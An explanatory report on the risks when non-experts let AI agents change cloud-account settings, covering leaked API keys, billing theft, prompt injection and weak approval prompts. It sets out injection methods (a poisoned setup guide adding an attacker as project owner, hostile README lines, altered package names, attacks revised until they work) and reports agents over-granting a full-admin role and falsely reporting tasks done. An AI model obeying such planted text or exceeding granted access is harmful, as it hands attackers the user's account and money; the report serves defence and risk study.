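# Letting AI agents change cloud settings for people who cannot check them

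## How a person hands a cloud account to an AI agent

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers, databases and file storage over the internet. Customers create and change these services by filling in forms on a website called the cloud console. Until recently, the people doing this were mostly engineers, but an AI agent can now do it for anyone who can describe the result they want. In this report, an AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as clicking in a browser or calling a provider's programming interface, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Some of the people who ask for this help are non-experts, who can say what they want from a cloud service but cannot judge whether a setting is safe or correct.

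In an invented example, the owner of a small clinic has a booking app that a relative built. She asks an AI agent to let patients log in with their Google accounts and upload a photo of a rash or wound before a visit. She doesn't mention the cloud, but on Google Cloud her request requires roughly seven changes.

| Change | What it does | A choice inside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a project | Opens a container for everything the app uses | Which Google account owns it |
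| Attach billing | Ties the project to a payment card | Whether anything limits the charges |
| Enable services | Switches on the provider's storage and hosting | Which of several similar names is the right one |
| Create a sign-in client | Registers the app with Google, which issues it an ID and a secret | Who may log in, and which web address receives the login |
| Create a storage bucket | Makes a place for the photos | Which country the photos sit in |
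| Set the bucket's access rules | Settles who can view, add or delete photos | Each patient, the staff, or anyone with the link |
| Deploy | Puts the new version of the app on the public internet | What the running app itself may touch |

She asked for two features, and the right-hand column holds seven decisions that she did not know she was making.

### What sits in one account

A cloud account is a customer's ongoing arrangement with a cloud provider. Anything the customer creates in the account, such as a server, database or storage bucket, is a resource. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "may read the files in this bucket" or "may do anything in this project", that the customer can give to a person or program. A credential is anything that proves the right to act in the account, such as a password, key, token or browser that is already logged in. The provider uses the credential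 to identify who is making a request, and the role to determine what that person or program may do.

A cloud account holds data, access rights and a payment method together. The provider charges for resources while they run, so it asks for a card. The resources also contain data, so the account stores the rules about who can reach that data. Large companies split the duties between a finance team that handles billing and developers who see only their own projects, and Google Cloud keeps billing permissions separate from project permissions to allow this. A clinic owner who opened the account herself normally holds all of those permissions, so her login reaches the patients' photos, the list of people who may see them, and the card. An agent working under that login reaches them too, unless somebody has given it a narrower role.

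### Why people hand the work over

The console is hard going for people outside the trade, and a small literature of rescue guides exists for those who get stuck in it. LaunchDock's *Google API Key Complete Guide* (2026) is for people who want to connect OpenClaw, an AI agent that they have installed themselves, to Gmail or Google Drive. LaunchDock assures them that getting stuck is normal, allows 15 to 20 minutes for the job, and marks five common mistakes along the way:

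- staying in an old project after creating a new one;
- enabling the Google Drive Activity API instead of the Google Drive API (an API is the interface through which programs use a service);
- forgetting to list oneself as a test user;
- choosing "Web application" where the form should read "Desktop app";
- asking for too much or too little permission.

Choosing the wrong API, leaving out the test user or choosing the wrong application type stops the connection from working, so the reader learns that something is wrong. Granting too much permission doesn't stop the connection from working. LaunchDock advises starting with read-only access, but its final check doesn't reveal whether the reader followed that advice. The reader asks OpenClaw for the five most recently modified files in Drive, and an agent that can delete every file will pass as easily as one that can only read them.

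A second set of instructions is written for an AI agent. Adom, which makes a tool for running Google's office programs from typed commands, publishes a "skill", a file of directions that an agent loads before a task. This one tells the agent how to set up a new organisation in the Google Cloud console through the user's own logged-in browser. Adom calls doing this by hand a "20-field console slog" and tells the agent to fill in every field, pausing only for the clicks that Adom wants a human to make.

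The two sets of instructions disagree on how to fill in the same forms. LaunchDock tells its readers to mark their app "External" and register it as a desktop app, while Adom tells the agent always to choose "Internal" for an organisation and to register a web application. Both are right for their own users, since LaunchDock writes for people with ordinary Gmail accounts and Adom for companies with Google Workspace, Google's paid office suite. The clinic's app is a web application, but it would need to be marked "External", because "Internal" would let in only members of the clinic's own Workspace and no patients. Even then, patients could log in only after the owner had moved the app out of its testing stage, in which Google admits only listed test users. An owner who read both sets of instructions would have little way to work this out, so it is reasonable to hand the form to an agent.

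In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) describe medicine as full of software needs too niche for a company to serve and too small to justify paying a developer. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a language model. The paper is a review by early adopters, so it is better evidence of why clinicians vibe code than of how many do. For beginners, they favour browser-based platforms that bundle the database and hosting with the code editor. They rate agents as harder to learn and less transparent, and suggest them mainly for professional developers.

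*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how a primary school teacher who is not a programmer made an app for managing school trips. She wrote a description of the app in Romanian, to which her co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical sentences. Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, and publishing it online took another three. Testing took more than 24 hours of work. The teacher checked how the app behaved, while her co-author checked the database and the queries. One fault was that a list of families who owed money showed every pupil enrolled in a trip. This is a single case with an expert at hand, and the app held demonstration data. The clinic owner could check how an app behaves, as the teacher did, but she has nobody to check the database and the queries.

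### How many non-experts do this

There appears to be no public figure for how many non-experts let an agent change settings in a cloud account. The closest figures cover agent use in general. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (June 2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users of Codex, an agent first built for programming. About 20 percent of them, or roughly a million people, were knowledge workers other than developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports growth since August 2025 of 137-fold among non-developers with individual plans and 189-fold among those in organisations. These multiples are so large in good part because the starting numbers were small. The knowledge workers used Codex mainly for reports, spreadsheets and similar documents, and software remained the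 core use overall, as Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) noted.

Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, are a little more relevant to the clinic. Anthropic found that over seven months its use shifted towards doing work from start to finish, including deploying and running code. According to Digital Today's report on the same study, which covered about 400,000 sessions, growth outside software jobs was strongest in management, sales and law. Deployment is the last of the clinic's seven changes, but a person can deploy an app through a hosting platform without opening a cloud console. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 published tools that agents can call and finds them concentrated in technical work. But counts of tools and downloads don't show who uses them, and a non-expert may be directing a technical tool. The claim that a number of non-experts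 now delegate cloud changes is therefore an inference from fast general growth and from the guides and skills made for them.

### The loop, and what the user sees of it

An agent in a browser repeats a short cycle. Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers who build such agents, divides the cycle into four steps. Suppose the agent has reached the page for naming the clinic's photo bucket.

1. **Read.** A program on the user's side sends the model her request and a screenshot of the page. She sees her own words in a chat panel, and in some products a plan to approve before anything starts.
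2. **Choose.** The model returns a proposed action, for instance to type "clinic-photos" at a certain point on the screen. A safety system may attach a flag that requires a person's confirmation. The user sees a line of commentary at most.
3. **Act.** The program types the text, or first puts the question to the user if the action carries a flag. If she is watching the tab, she sees the field fill up.
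4. **Read the result.** The program takes a new screenshot, adds the page's address and sends both to the model. She sees whatever page has now loaded, and the cycle starts again.

Agents that use typed commands or a provider's programming interface follow the same cycle, but they read the provider's text reply instead of a screenshot. The user sees commands and output scroll past, and a non-expert learns less from these than from a web page.

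In Google's sample code, the loop ends when the model's reply contains no further action or when a preset number of turns runs out. The program then prints the closing message and stops. It never compares the state of the account with what the user wanted, so "finished" means that the model proposed nothing more. Google's help page for an agent in its own browser, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists among the agent's possible mistakes confirming that a task is done when it isn't.

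How closely a user follows the agent's work between start and finish depends on the product and on her patience. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, puts its tabs in a coloured group and can send a notification when it needs permission or has finished. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* presents the agent's ability to keep working while the user is in other tabs as an advantage. Adom's skill shows more of the work. The agent takes a screenshot before and after each action, writes captions such as "Step 3/6" on the screen, and gives the user a link to review every screenshot on her phone.

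When the loop stops for a person, the question can be very simple. In a sample from Google's *Computer Use model and tool*, the guide's version for Google Cloud customers, the model runs into a CAPTCHA, and the program prints a short explanation and asks whether to proceed, yes or no. Users of Claude Code often get a choice between yes, yes for the rest of the session, and no. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for non-technical people, advises, "If you aren't sure, say no." The clinic owner would be unsure about most of the seven changes, so following this advice strictly would end the job at the first of those.

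Adom leaves certain clicks to the user, including the final "Create" on the sign-in client, reasoning that she should see what she is approving. The agent chooses and types every value on the form, then shows her a screenshot, tells her exactly what to click and waits. Her click confirms that a person was present, but it confirms more than that only if she understands the form.

### Three ways in

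The agent needs a credential, which a user can supply in three main ways. They differ in whose name appears in the provider's records and in how much of the account the agent can access.

| Way in | Whose identity the provider records | How far it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed-in browser | The user's, as if she had clicked herself | All that she can do in the console, and often every other site where she is logged in |
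| Key or command-line login | The user's for a command-line login; a program's own identity for some keys; only the project for a plain API key | Whatever roles that identity holds, or the services that accept the key |
| Connector with its own permissions | Usually the user's, with the connector's registration beside it; sometimes a separate identity | The permissions on the consent screen, within what the user herself may do |

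The signed-in browser is the easiest option for a non-expert, because she has already logged in. It also gives an agent the widest access of the three for someone in the clinic owner's position. Google warns on its help page that Gemini's auto browse can access the same sites as the user, including those she is signed in to. ChatGPT can use either a separate built-in browser or the user's regular Chrome, with her logins in place, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. The built-in browser of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can import the cookies that keep a person logged in elsewhere. Anthropic selects every site in the import list by default, so the user has to clear the ones she wants to keep out. ChatGPT's agent can also change account settings on sites where the user has signed it in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Some websites offer tools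 that ChatGPT can call directly through the user's session, and OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* cautions that these may include functions that the visible page lacks.

The provider sees the user, so it matters which account is logged in. Adom says its setup most often goes wrong because of the wrong Google account, which becomes the project's owner and which every later step depends on. The agent must therefore list the browser's profiles, find the one with the right email address, open its own window and check the account name in the corner. Adom added the separate window because a command without one once acted on a user's active tab and destroyed her other AI conversations.

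A remote browser gives the agent access to fewer of the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers and has none of the user's existing logins. She signs in to each site through a form that hides her password from the model, and she stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or she clears it. On those sites, the agent has as much access as it would in her own browser, and the cloud provider still records the agent's actions as hers.

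An agent with a key or a command-line login does not need the console. The user logs in once from a terminal, a window for typed commands, or pastes in a key, and the agent sends instructions straight to the provider. The login usually carries all the user's roles, as a browser session does. A key can instead belong to a program with its own role, which makes the records clearer and the agent's access adjustable, but somebody has to create that role. Keys are also easy to copy, and many work until someone revokes them. Some non-experts use this method. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that the company was surprised when people who had never opened a terminal took up Claude Code, and that others still found the terminal intimidating.

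A connector is software that links the agent to one service through the service's official interface. The user approves a list of permissions on a consent screen, and the provider issues an access token, a credential that may be limited in time and in what it permits. LaunchDock gives the example of choosing between permission to read Drive files and permission to read, write and delete them. Adom has the agent ask the user to choose between "safe" and "full" permissions, and recommends the safe set, which leaves the power to delete everything off the consent screen. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app over the cloud browser when the app can do the task. However, a connector's maker decides which permissions it requests, and one that requests full control of a cloud account gives the agent about as much access as the owner's browser would.

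An agent can use one kind of access to set up another. In a single guided setup, Adom's agent starts in the user's logged-in browser, creates the sign-in client there, reads the client's secret off the screen and stores it in a file on her machine. It must never repeat the secret in the chat. After a final consent screen, the command-line tool has its own access, which outlasts the browser session, and the user's AI can read her email and post messages in her name.

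### What the makers advise on sensitive work

The companies that sell these agents advise against using them for much of what the clinic needs. In its developer guide, Google recommends avoiding Computer Use, which it still labels a preview, for critical decisions, sensitive data and actions "where serious errors cannot be corrected". Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension for medical information, for work accounts with sensitive company data, or on sites that hold other people's personal information. All three warnings would apply to the clinic's console once patients had uploaded photos. Anthropic also says that anything visible in the agent's tabs enters the conversation as a screenshot, and suggests using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. The extension is off by default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's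 settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and the contract that covers patient data does not cover the extension even after an administrator turns it on.

The companies that make these agents bar them from some steps and design them to ask for confirmation before others. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars the agent from making purchases, creating accounts, handling card data and making permanent deletions, whatever mode the user picks, and requires her explicit consent for changes to permission settings. The clinic owner would therefore enter her card herself, and the agent would have to ask before it changed who can see the photos. Gemini's auto browse may hand control to the user for the final step of a payment or for terms of service, and it is meant to ask before it modifies her data or submits a form. OpenAI designs ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before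 actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment.

Money and irreversibility are sensible tests, but they may miss a change to the bucket's access rule. The owner can make a public bucket private again in seconds, so the change looks easy to reverse, but strangers keep any copies they made in the meantime. Google's sample safety rules for developers tell the model to fill everything in and stop before the final irreversible click for a list of categories that covers purchases, messages, health records and sharing files with third parties. Under these rules, the agent should carry out anything outside the list without stopping. No category names cloud access settings, so to stop, the model would have to recognise a checkbox about public access as a way of sharing health records.

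Google and Anthropic both hold users responsible for what the agent does on their behalf, including its mistakes, and Google calls monitoring the most important protection. That is fair to ask of someone buying concert tickets, who can tell whether the ticket is right, but the clinic owner can watch every screen and still not know whether an access rule is correct. She could more readily use the advice of Ong and colleagues, who want a second person to review the logic of a scheduling tool that a team shares, a named individual to maintain it, and the IT or information governance team to know that it exists. Their advice assumes a hospital with such a team, and a small clinic may have to pay an outsider for the review.

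## How logins, keys and tokens leak or are misused

An AI agent carrying out the clinic owner's request handles several secrets, including her Google login and the sign-in client's secret. If the booking page shows patients a map, the agent also creates an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a service, often at the key owner's expense. Providers generally can't tell who sent a valid password or key, so anyone with a copy can use it until it expires or the owner cancels it. Copies end up in places a non-expert would not think to check.

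| Where the credential ends up | Who can read it | How long it works | How to cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password typed into a chat | The model, the company that runs it, and anyone who can open the saved conversation | Until the user changes it, though a second login step may stop a thief | Change the password and log out all other devices |
| Key shown on a screen the agent reads | The same people, because the screenshot joins the conversation | Usually until someone disables it | Create a new key and disable the old one |
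| Key saved in a project file | Any person or program that can open the folder or a copy of it | Usually until someone disables it | Disable the key; deleting the file leaves the key working |
| Key in a web page's code | Every visitor, and every program that scans the web | Until someone disables it or the provider detects the leak | Disable the key and keep its replacement on a server |
| Access token with broad permissions | The program that holds it, and anyone who takes over that program | Until it expires, if it has an expiry date | Withdraw the program's access in the account settings |

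### In the chat and on the screen

Before July 2026, a user who wanted Claude to log in somewhere generally had two options, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic's Claude* (2026). She could paste the password into the conversation, where the model could read it, or stop the agent and log in by hand each time. Pasting is easier for someone who delegated the work to avoid doing it herself, but it leaves a copy of the password in the conversation. Anthropic saves Claude in Chrome's side-panel sessions to the user's history, which she can reopen on her other devices, so anyone who picks up her unlocked tablet can find the password there.

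A key can reach the model without anyone typing it, because consoles display new keys for the customer to copy and an agent that works from screenshots sends that page to the model. The automatic check on Claude's actions can also receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot in its record of the check. Adom's rule against repeating the secret in the chat doesn't keep it from the model, which has already received it in the screenshot.

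The readers of these copies are mostly the user and the AI company, a far smaller group than the visitors to a public web page. The user can end the exposure by changing the password or replacing the key after the task. A non-expert may need someone to tell her there is a key to replace.

### In project files and public pages

An app needs its keys while it runs, so whoever builds it has to store them somewhere. Google tells developers to treat a key for Gemini, its family of language models, like a password. It also tells them to keep the key out of shared code and never put it in the code of a web page or mobile app, where users can extract it.

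A key can leak even when a developer tries to keep it secret. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a forum post asking Google for a refund, describes a small prototype made from sample code exported from Google AI Studio. The developer had deliberately kept the Gemini API key out of the code by putting it in a ".env" file, the customary place for secrets. But the sample gave the key a name beginning with "VITE_", and Vite, the tool it used to assemble web pages, copies values with such names into the code that every visitor's browser downloads. On April 28, 2026, after the project had sat idle since November, someone used the key to run up about $6,000 in charges in roughly 40 minutes.

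Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, had a separate key for each project, two-factor authentication and audit logs. He still woke up to a bill of about $18,400 because he had forgotten a key in a project he had published, Tom's Hardware reports in *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. Both victims worked with software for a living, which suggests that a non-expert would be at greater risk. If she asked her agent whether the key was safe and it showed her the ".env" file, the file would look the way guides had told her to expect, even if the key had leaked.

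### Keys that gain powers later

For more than a decade, Google told developers that some of its keys were not secrets at all. A website that displays a Google map carries a Maps key in the page's code, because each visitor's browser has to present it, and Google's instructions were to paste it there. Joe Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a February 2026 disclosure for the security firm Truffle Security, described how such a key could become dangerous without anyone touching it:

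1. Someone creates a key for Maps and publishes it in the page. By default, the key works for every service enabled in the project.
2. Months or years later, someone enables the Gemini API in the same project.
3. The old key now works for Gemini too. Google sends no warning, and the page's code looks the same as before.

A thief only had to open the page's source and copy the key. He could then use Gemini at the owner's expense and read any files the owner had uploaded there. Leon's team searched a large public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem, some belonging to banks, security companies and Google itself. Google at first said the behaviour was intended, but reclassified it as a bug after the team showed it examples from Google's own websites.

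An agent working for a non-expert could easily make both changes, months apart, and each would be correct by itself. The nearest documented case is *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a forum post by Lúcio, a Brazilian who runs the website of his family's tyre shop. He is not a complete novice, since he also hosts sites for his other businesses, and the account is his own. In 2021 he created a Maps key for the shop's public site. In December 2025 he used Google AI Studio to build a small app for classifying tyres and approved its request to enable the Gemini API. AI Studio limited the new keys it made to Gemini, but the 2021 key also gained access to Gemini.

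According to the logs that Lúcio collected afterwards, someone tried the old key with one call a day on June 8 and 9, 2026. A test of 104 calls followed on June 10, and the attack began three hours later, with 515,226 calls in its first hour. Google charged the family's card about $7,500, and another $6,500 was pending. There was no sign in the logs that anyone else had entered Lúcio's account or changed a setting. He had answered one approval prompt, and nothing in it suggested that his answer would affect a key from 2021.

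In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a team describes a similar case. Their project had used Firebase, Google's toolkit for app builders, only for logins, which were also the first feature the clinic owner requested. After the team added a small AI feature, strangers used the project's unrestricted browser key to run up more than €54,000 in charges overnight.

Google closed this route on June 19, 2026, nine days after the attack on the tyre shop, when the Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted keys (Truffle Security, *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, 2026). Google also scheduled the older type of key to stop working with Gemini altogether in September. The replacement, the "auth key", belongs to a program's identity and works only for Gemini by default.

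The change does not protect a key that someone creates for Gemini and then publishes by mistake, as the developer with the Vite prototype did. In a reply to the Firebase team, Logan Kilpatrick of Google warned that a key in a page's code can run up charges even if it is restricted. He added that Google can often detect a published key and shut it down, and that it did so within minutes when he leaked one of his own.

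### What thieves do with a key

Attackers took long-lived access keys from one of a three-person agency's rented servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, which rents out language models on Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS charged the agency $14,000 for a single day, when its bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot and had given it existing keys. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* retells the case from a LinkedIn post by Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant.

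Two defaults made the loss larger. The keys carried a ready-made permission called Bedrock Full Access, which covers far more than a chatbot needs. AWS had also stopped requiring customers to turn on each model, so from 2025 every model was available from the start. The agency had designed its chatbot for Haiku, a small, cheap model, and expected a bill of under $100. If the keys had been limited to Haiku, the thieves could not have used the more expensive models. InfoQ adds that servers on AWS have not needed long-lived keys for over a decade, because a role can supply temporary credentials.

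The agency's staff made these choices themselves, without an AI agent, but an agent could easily make the same ones for a non-expert. An agent that has to get a chatbot working may well use a working key it finds in the project folder, and a user who sees the chatbot answer would have no reason to object.

The theft of a Gemini key from a three-developer firm in Mexico cost much more. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* relies on a Reddit post by a member of the firm who writes as RatonVaquero. The firm usually spent $180 a month on Gemini, but the thief ran up $82,314.44 in charges for text and images in 48 hours. RatonVaquero didn't know how the thief had obtained the key. Other Reddit users suspected that the cause was the change Leon had described in what old keys could do. A Google representative initially cited the customer's share of responsibility for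 security and suggested that the charges would stand, and RatonVaquero feared bankruptcy.

Thieves want keys for AI models because they are easy to turn into money. Igor Zhdanko, a software architect quoted by InfoQ, points out that someone who steals an ordinary cloud key still has to build something profitable with it, such as a group of servers that mine cryptocurrency. A thief with a language model key can sell access to the model immediately. Being small therefore does little to protect a business. A clinic's key is worth as much to a thief as a bank's if the provider allows the same spending on both. Truffle Security heard from a Canadian small-business owner with a $10,000 bill.

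### Cancelling a key in time

A customer can disable a key in seconds, but the alert usually comes late. TechRadar reports that a solo developer cancelled a key within minutes of a billing alert. By then, the charges had reached $15,400 because Google's billing data lagged behind actual use.

Google's checklist for a leaked key is to create a new key, update the app to use it, and disable the old key only once the new one works, so the app keeps running. But at the pace of the Vite theft, a stolen key costs about $150 a minute, and a non-expert may need hours to replace a key in an app she did not write. For a small business, it makes more sense to disable the leaked key first and accept an outage.

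She may also not know which of several keys has leaked. Lúcio first disabled the Gemini service in his project, which stops every key from using it, and then replaced and restricted the keys. The developer of the Vite prototype deleted all the remaining projects in the account. That also works, but in the clinic's account it would delete the patients' photos.

### Letting a password manager fill in the login

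1Password, the maker of a password manager, launched 1Password for Claude in July 2026 so that users no longer have to paste passwords into the chat. It runs on Macs and is still in beta. When Claude reaches a login page during a task, the login proceeds as follows:

1. Claude asks 1Password for a login and can attach a reason. 1Password treats the request as an unverified claim, so nothing written in it can release a password.
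2. 1Password shows the user which stored login fits the site. She approves it, picks another or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password fills in the login and submits the form, but only if the site matches an address saved with that login.
4. If the login fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.

Claude learns which login it used, including the username, but never receives the password or a one-time code. 1Password also checks that the page's address matches the one saved with the login, so it would not fill in a password on a convincing copy of Google's login page. This is especially useful to a non-expert, who might type her password there.

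The product handles only usernames, passwords and one-time codes. It doesn't support passkeys, which replace the password with a fingerprint or device PIN, and 1Password warns that logging in to other sites through a "Sign in with Google" button may not work. The product also doesn't protect a new API key that the console displays after Claude has logged in.

The largest limit of 1Password for Claude is that, according to 1Password, its guarantees don't cover what the agent does on a site once it is signed in as the user. 1Password discards its temporary copy of the password when the task ends, or after nine hours at most, but the website controls how long the browser stays logged in. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* tells users that access ends when the task is complete. This means access to the stored password, though a non-expert could take it to mean access to her cloud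 account. Once the clinic owner approves a single use of her Google Cloud password, Claude can do anything in the console that she can.

### Hostile text and the confused deputy

An agent can misuse a login even if nobody has stolen it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a page, file or message to make an agent act against its user's wishes. The text may be white on a white background so that people don't see it, or it may sit in plain view among ordinary instructions.

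Suppose the clinic owner's agent gets stuck on the rules for the photo bucket and opens a setup guide it found through a search. Nine of the guide's ten steps are correct, but the tenth is to add an attacker's email address as an owner of the project, supposedly so that a support team can verify the uploads. The agent adds the address using the clinic owner's login, and Google records the change as hers. The attacker is now an owner of her project without ever having seen her password, and changing the password would not remove him.

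Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that acts with authority someone has given it, and it is confused when a person who lacks that authority tricks it into acting for them. Google confirms that the clinic owner's account may add an owner to the project, but does not check whether the idea came from her or from a stranger's web page. The model receives her instructions and the page's contents as text in the same conversation.

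Setup guides suit this attack because an agent opens them in order to follow them. Kao, Li and colleagues tested this in *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) using README files, the instructions that accompany a piece of software. The hostile lines looked like routine advice, such as a suggestion to back up a certain file or an appeal to company policy. A commercial agent with access to the computer's files and command line sent private data to the attacker in up to 85 percent of trials. It also followed links from the README and obeyed instructions on the linked pages. None of the 15 people in a user study noticed the planted text. The setting was software installation by developers, so the 85 percent figure doesn't carry over to a browser agent in a cloud console. However, a non-expert is unlikely to read a setup guide more critically than those 15 people did.

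An attacker may not need a suspicious instruction to compromise an agent. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) examines guides in which the attacker changes only the name, version or source of a package that the agent should install. An agent may install a package despite a misspelled name that might make a careful developer pause. A non-expert watching the screen would not know the correct spelling.

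### How often the attacks work

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports August 2026 results from a new test. Anthropic replaced its previous test because none of the attacks in it still succeeded against its current models, even without added safeguards. The new test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who are paid to break into systems before criminals do. Anthropic counted only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes never opens the page containing the attack. Without added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and 3.8 percent of the time against Opus 5.

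Anthropic then turned on probes, which scan what the agent reads for signs of an attack, and a safety classifier, which checks each action before it runs. With both on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5, another current model. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low severity.

These figures are far better than those of Anthropic's 2025 pilot, in which attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time across 123 test cases. Safeguards reduced that to 11.2 percent, which Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, still called catastrophic. But results from different tests aren't directly comparable. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that only 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of the day. On the newer test, attacks succeeded 16.7 percent of the time against the same model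 with the strongest safeguards from that month. The model's settings and the grading also changed between the tests, but better attacks probably explain most of the difference. The zero for Opus 5 also applies only to the attacks that Anthropic had collected by August 2026, and Anthropic tells users that the risk is not zero.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, so outside results matter, and they vary widely. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried 140 multi-step attacks in a browser on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. None succeeded, though with a sample of that size the true success rate could be as high as 2.6 percent. When Saban used the same models as coding agents and hid the attacks in skills like the one that Adom publishes, up to 100 percent succeeded. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly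 for the browser, where most researchers attack them. A non-expert who installs a skill to get help with the console may therefore be moving her agent out of the browser and into a setting where it is less well defended.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to make agents perform 37 harmful behaviours. Attacks succeeded in about 1 percent of the chats with Opus 4.5 when it operated a computer. But with so many people trying, at least one attack on Opus 4.5 worked for 13 of the 37 behaviours, and at least one on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked for each of the 37. These models are older, but a low success rate per attempt still protects a user poorly if attackers can make thousands of attempts.

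The highest success rates come from a test in which the attacker learns from failure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected real injections from pages that a working browser agent had visited over the previous year. Some of these attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when copied unchanged into test pages. The team then had a program study why each attempt had failed and rewrite the text, and the average success rate across the agents rose to 78.79 percent. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes a competing browser, and the team ran the agents in its own test environment, so the figure is not a failure rate for Claude in Chrome or any other product as sold. The result does suggest why Saban's fixed, handwritten attacks failed where others succeed. Someone writing a poisoned setup guide can also test it on a popular agent and revise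 it until the attack works, then wait for people stuck on the same form to use it.

Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same text while carrying out a task. Screening pages beforehand also causes false alarms. The best general-purpose model they tried as a detector wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven, and a non-expert can't tell whether a warning is right. Anthropic advises users to stop a task if Claude opens unexpected sites or asks for sensitive information, but almost every page in a cloud console is unexpected to someone who has never used one. Its advice to start with trusted sites is easier to follow, because the clinic owner can tell the agent to work only from Google's own documentation.

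## Why asking the user to approve each step often fails

In an approval prompt, the agent stops and asks the user to allow or refuse an action. In principle, this protects her from both a hijacked agent and one that has made a bad choice, because she can refuse the action whatever caused it. In the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but caution that the evidence is considerably more mature for some principles than for others.

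A prompt stops a bad change only if the product shows the user the risky action, she is still paying attention when it appears, and she understands what it would do. A simple model gives each of these conditions a number:

chance of catching a bad change = f × a × u

Here f is the chance that the product shows her the risky action, a is the chance that she is paying attention when it does, and u is the chance that an attentive user recognises the action as bad. The values below are made up for illustration.

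| Reviewer | f | a | u | Chance of catching the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | About 65% |
| Non-expert | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | About 7% |
| Non-expert who pays closer attention | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | About 9% |
| Non-expert with a clearer prompt | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | About 22% |

The result cannot exceed the smallest of the three numbers. If u is 0.1, a non-expert who sees every risky action and reads every prompt in full still catches only 10 percent of bad changes. Following Google's advice to monitor the agent closely raises a, which helps an expert a lot but a non-expert very little.

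The model of user approval does not account for refusals made on a hunch. If the clinic owner said no whenever she was unsure, she would catch most bad changes but never finish the job.

### One prompt from the clinic

Suppose the clinic's booking app is running, but patients' photos fail to upload because the app has no permission to write to the storage bucket. On Google Cloud, a running app has an identity of its own, called a service account, and somebody has to give that identity a role. The agent decides to give it Editor, a ready-made role that lets its holder view, change and delete most of what a project contains. If the agent works through typed commands, the clinic owner sees something like this, with a choice of yes or no:

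`gcloud projects add-iam-policy-binding clinic-booking --member="serviceAccount:booking-app@clinic-booking.iam.gserviceaccount.com" --role="roles/editor"`

The command is complete and accurate, so f is 1 for this prompt. But it leaves out most of what she would need to know to make the decision:

- The role covers the whole project, when the app only needs one bucket.
- A narrower role would also fix the uploads.
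- The role stays in force after the agent has finished, until somebody removes it.
- Anyone who finds a flaw in the app and takes control of it could use the role to delete the clinic's database or start servers at the clinic's expense.

An engineer who knows Google Cloud would notice the first two points immediately from the words "projects" and "editor". The clinic owner sees that the agent is fixing the uploads, which she wants, so she clicks yes. She can test whether the uploads work, and they do, so she concludes that she chose well, even though they would also have worked with the narrower role.

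Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it, so the case doesn't show whether a person would have.

### Prompts that tell the user too little

The largest collection of cases in which approval failed concerns files on people's own computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. Some reports involved both problems.

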